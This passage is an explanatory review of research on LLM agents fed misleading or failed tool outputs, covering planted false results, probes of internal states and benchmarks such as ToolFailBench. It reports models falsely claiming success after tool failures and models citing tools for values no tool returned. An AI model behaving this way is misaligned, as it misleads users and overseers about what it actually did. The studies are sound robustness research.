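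The models' internal states also seem to contain information about the error. Yang and colleagues could use the states of three models just after a tool result to distinguish false code output from correct output almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.993), even though the models had accepted both. A classifier may partly be detecting superficial oddities in the altered numbers. Adjusting the internal states along the difference between those for false and correct output made models adopt false output less often in some settings, but strong adjustments also reduced accuracy when the output was correct.

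The Disclose prompt was meant to make models report such conflicts. Yang and colleagues scored responses by their final answer, so a model that gave the planted answer with a clear warning would still count as adopting it. The prompt may therefore have helped users more than its small effect on adoption suggests.

Instructions about honest reporting have worked well when a tool fails outright. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in which a tool had failed. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses, which fell to 9.3% with an instruction to be transparent and 0.8% with a "structured evidence contract". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that adding one sentence naming a failure state cut dishonest answers about tenfold. It also found that agents mostly reported the failure honestly if the tool's output declared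 it, but a plausible false search result contains no such declaration.

### When a misleading tool is worse than none

To judge whether a tool is worth having, an experimenter also needs to know how the agent would do if the tool returned nothing. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt, the available actions and the eight-step limit the same, and changed only what the tool returned. In the misleading condition, the search tool returned paragraphs from other pages instead of the evidence the agent had requested, and the calculator returned wrong numbers. HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and the other scores are accuracy.

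| Task and model | True results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Every agent did far worse with misleading results than with no results. But the search tasks probably don't measure whether agents believe false claims, because the misleading paragraphs were off the subject and didn't support one planted answer. GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 steps on average, which suggests that it failed because it kept searching for evidence it never found instead of answering from memory.

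When the search returned more plausible pages, chosen from those supplied with the same question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no results. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally, its score recovered to 39.1. A single misleading search did limited damage to this agent as long as good evidence was still available.

Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable produced only modest gains. Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that accepted a result only if repeated searches agreed, which helped Qwen2.5-7B but harmed Llama 3.1 8B. They explain that an agent that rejects evidence has to rely on its own knowledge, and Llama scored only 2.9 when it received no results. The agents also hedged more in the misleading conditions, but more hedging in Qwen's first step was associated with failure, so Qwen could express doubt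 and still follow misleading evidence.

Errors that tools make on their own may do less harm than these engineered ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to interpret images. When the agent was right before a call and the tool's output was wrong, the agent changed to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). In a separate test, when the tool falsely reported that an object in the image was absent, the score for the agent's belief that the object was present was 0.14, compared with 0.99 when the tool's output was consistent with the image. A sceptical prompt raised the lower score only to 0.46.

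### Models that ignore the tool

A model can also fail by ignoring a tool, for example when a user wants a current share price. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures this failure using 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In these tasks, a tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably remember, and the correct response is to use the tool's value.

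Seventeen of the 19 models called the tool and then ignored its result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11.2% of tasks and Llama 3.1 8B in 30.4%. These two also called tools on most of the questions that didn't need one, so a high call rate doesn't mean that a model uses the results. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B failed to call the tool more often than it ignored the result, with failures to call in 12% to 29% of tasks.

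Models ignored results most often in finance, where the median rate was 12.2%, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use remembered share prices and market values instead of the tool's figures. This comparison uses a strict text check that can count a paraphrase as an ignored result. The benchmark also doesn't test what each model remembers, so some of the wrong values may be made up rather than remembered.

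Soni left two models out of the main comparison because they made no working tool calls. Several of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values that no tool had returned.
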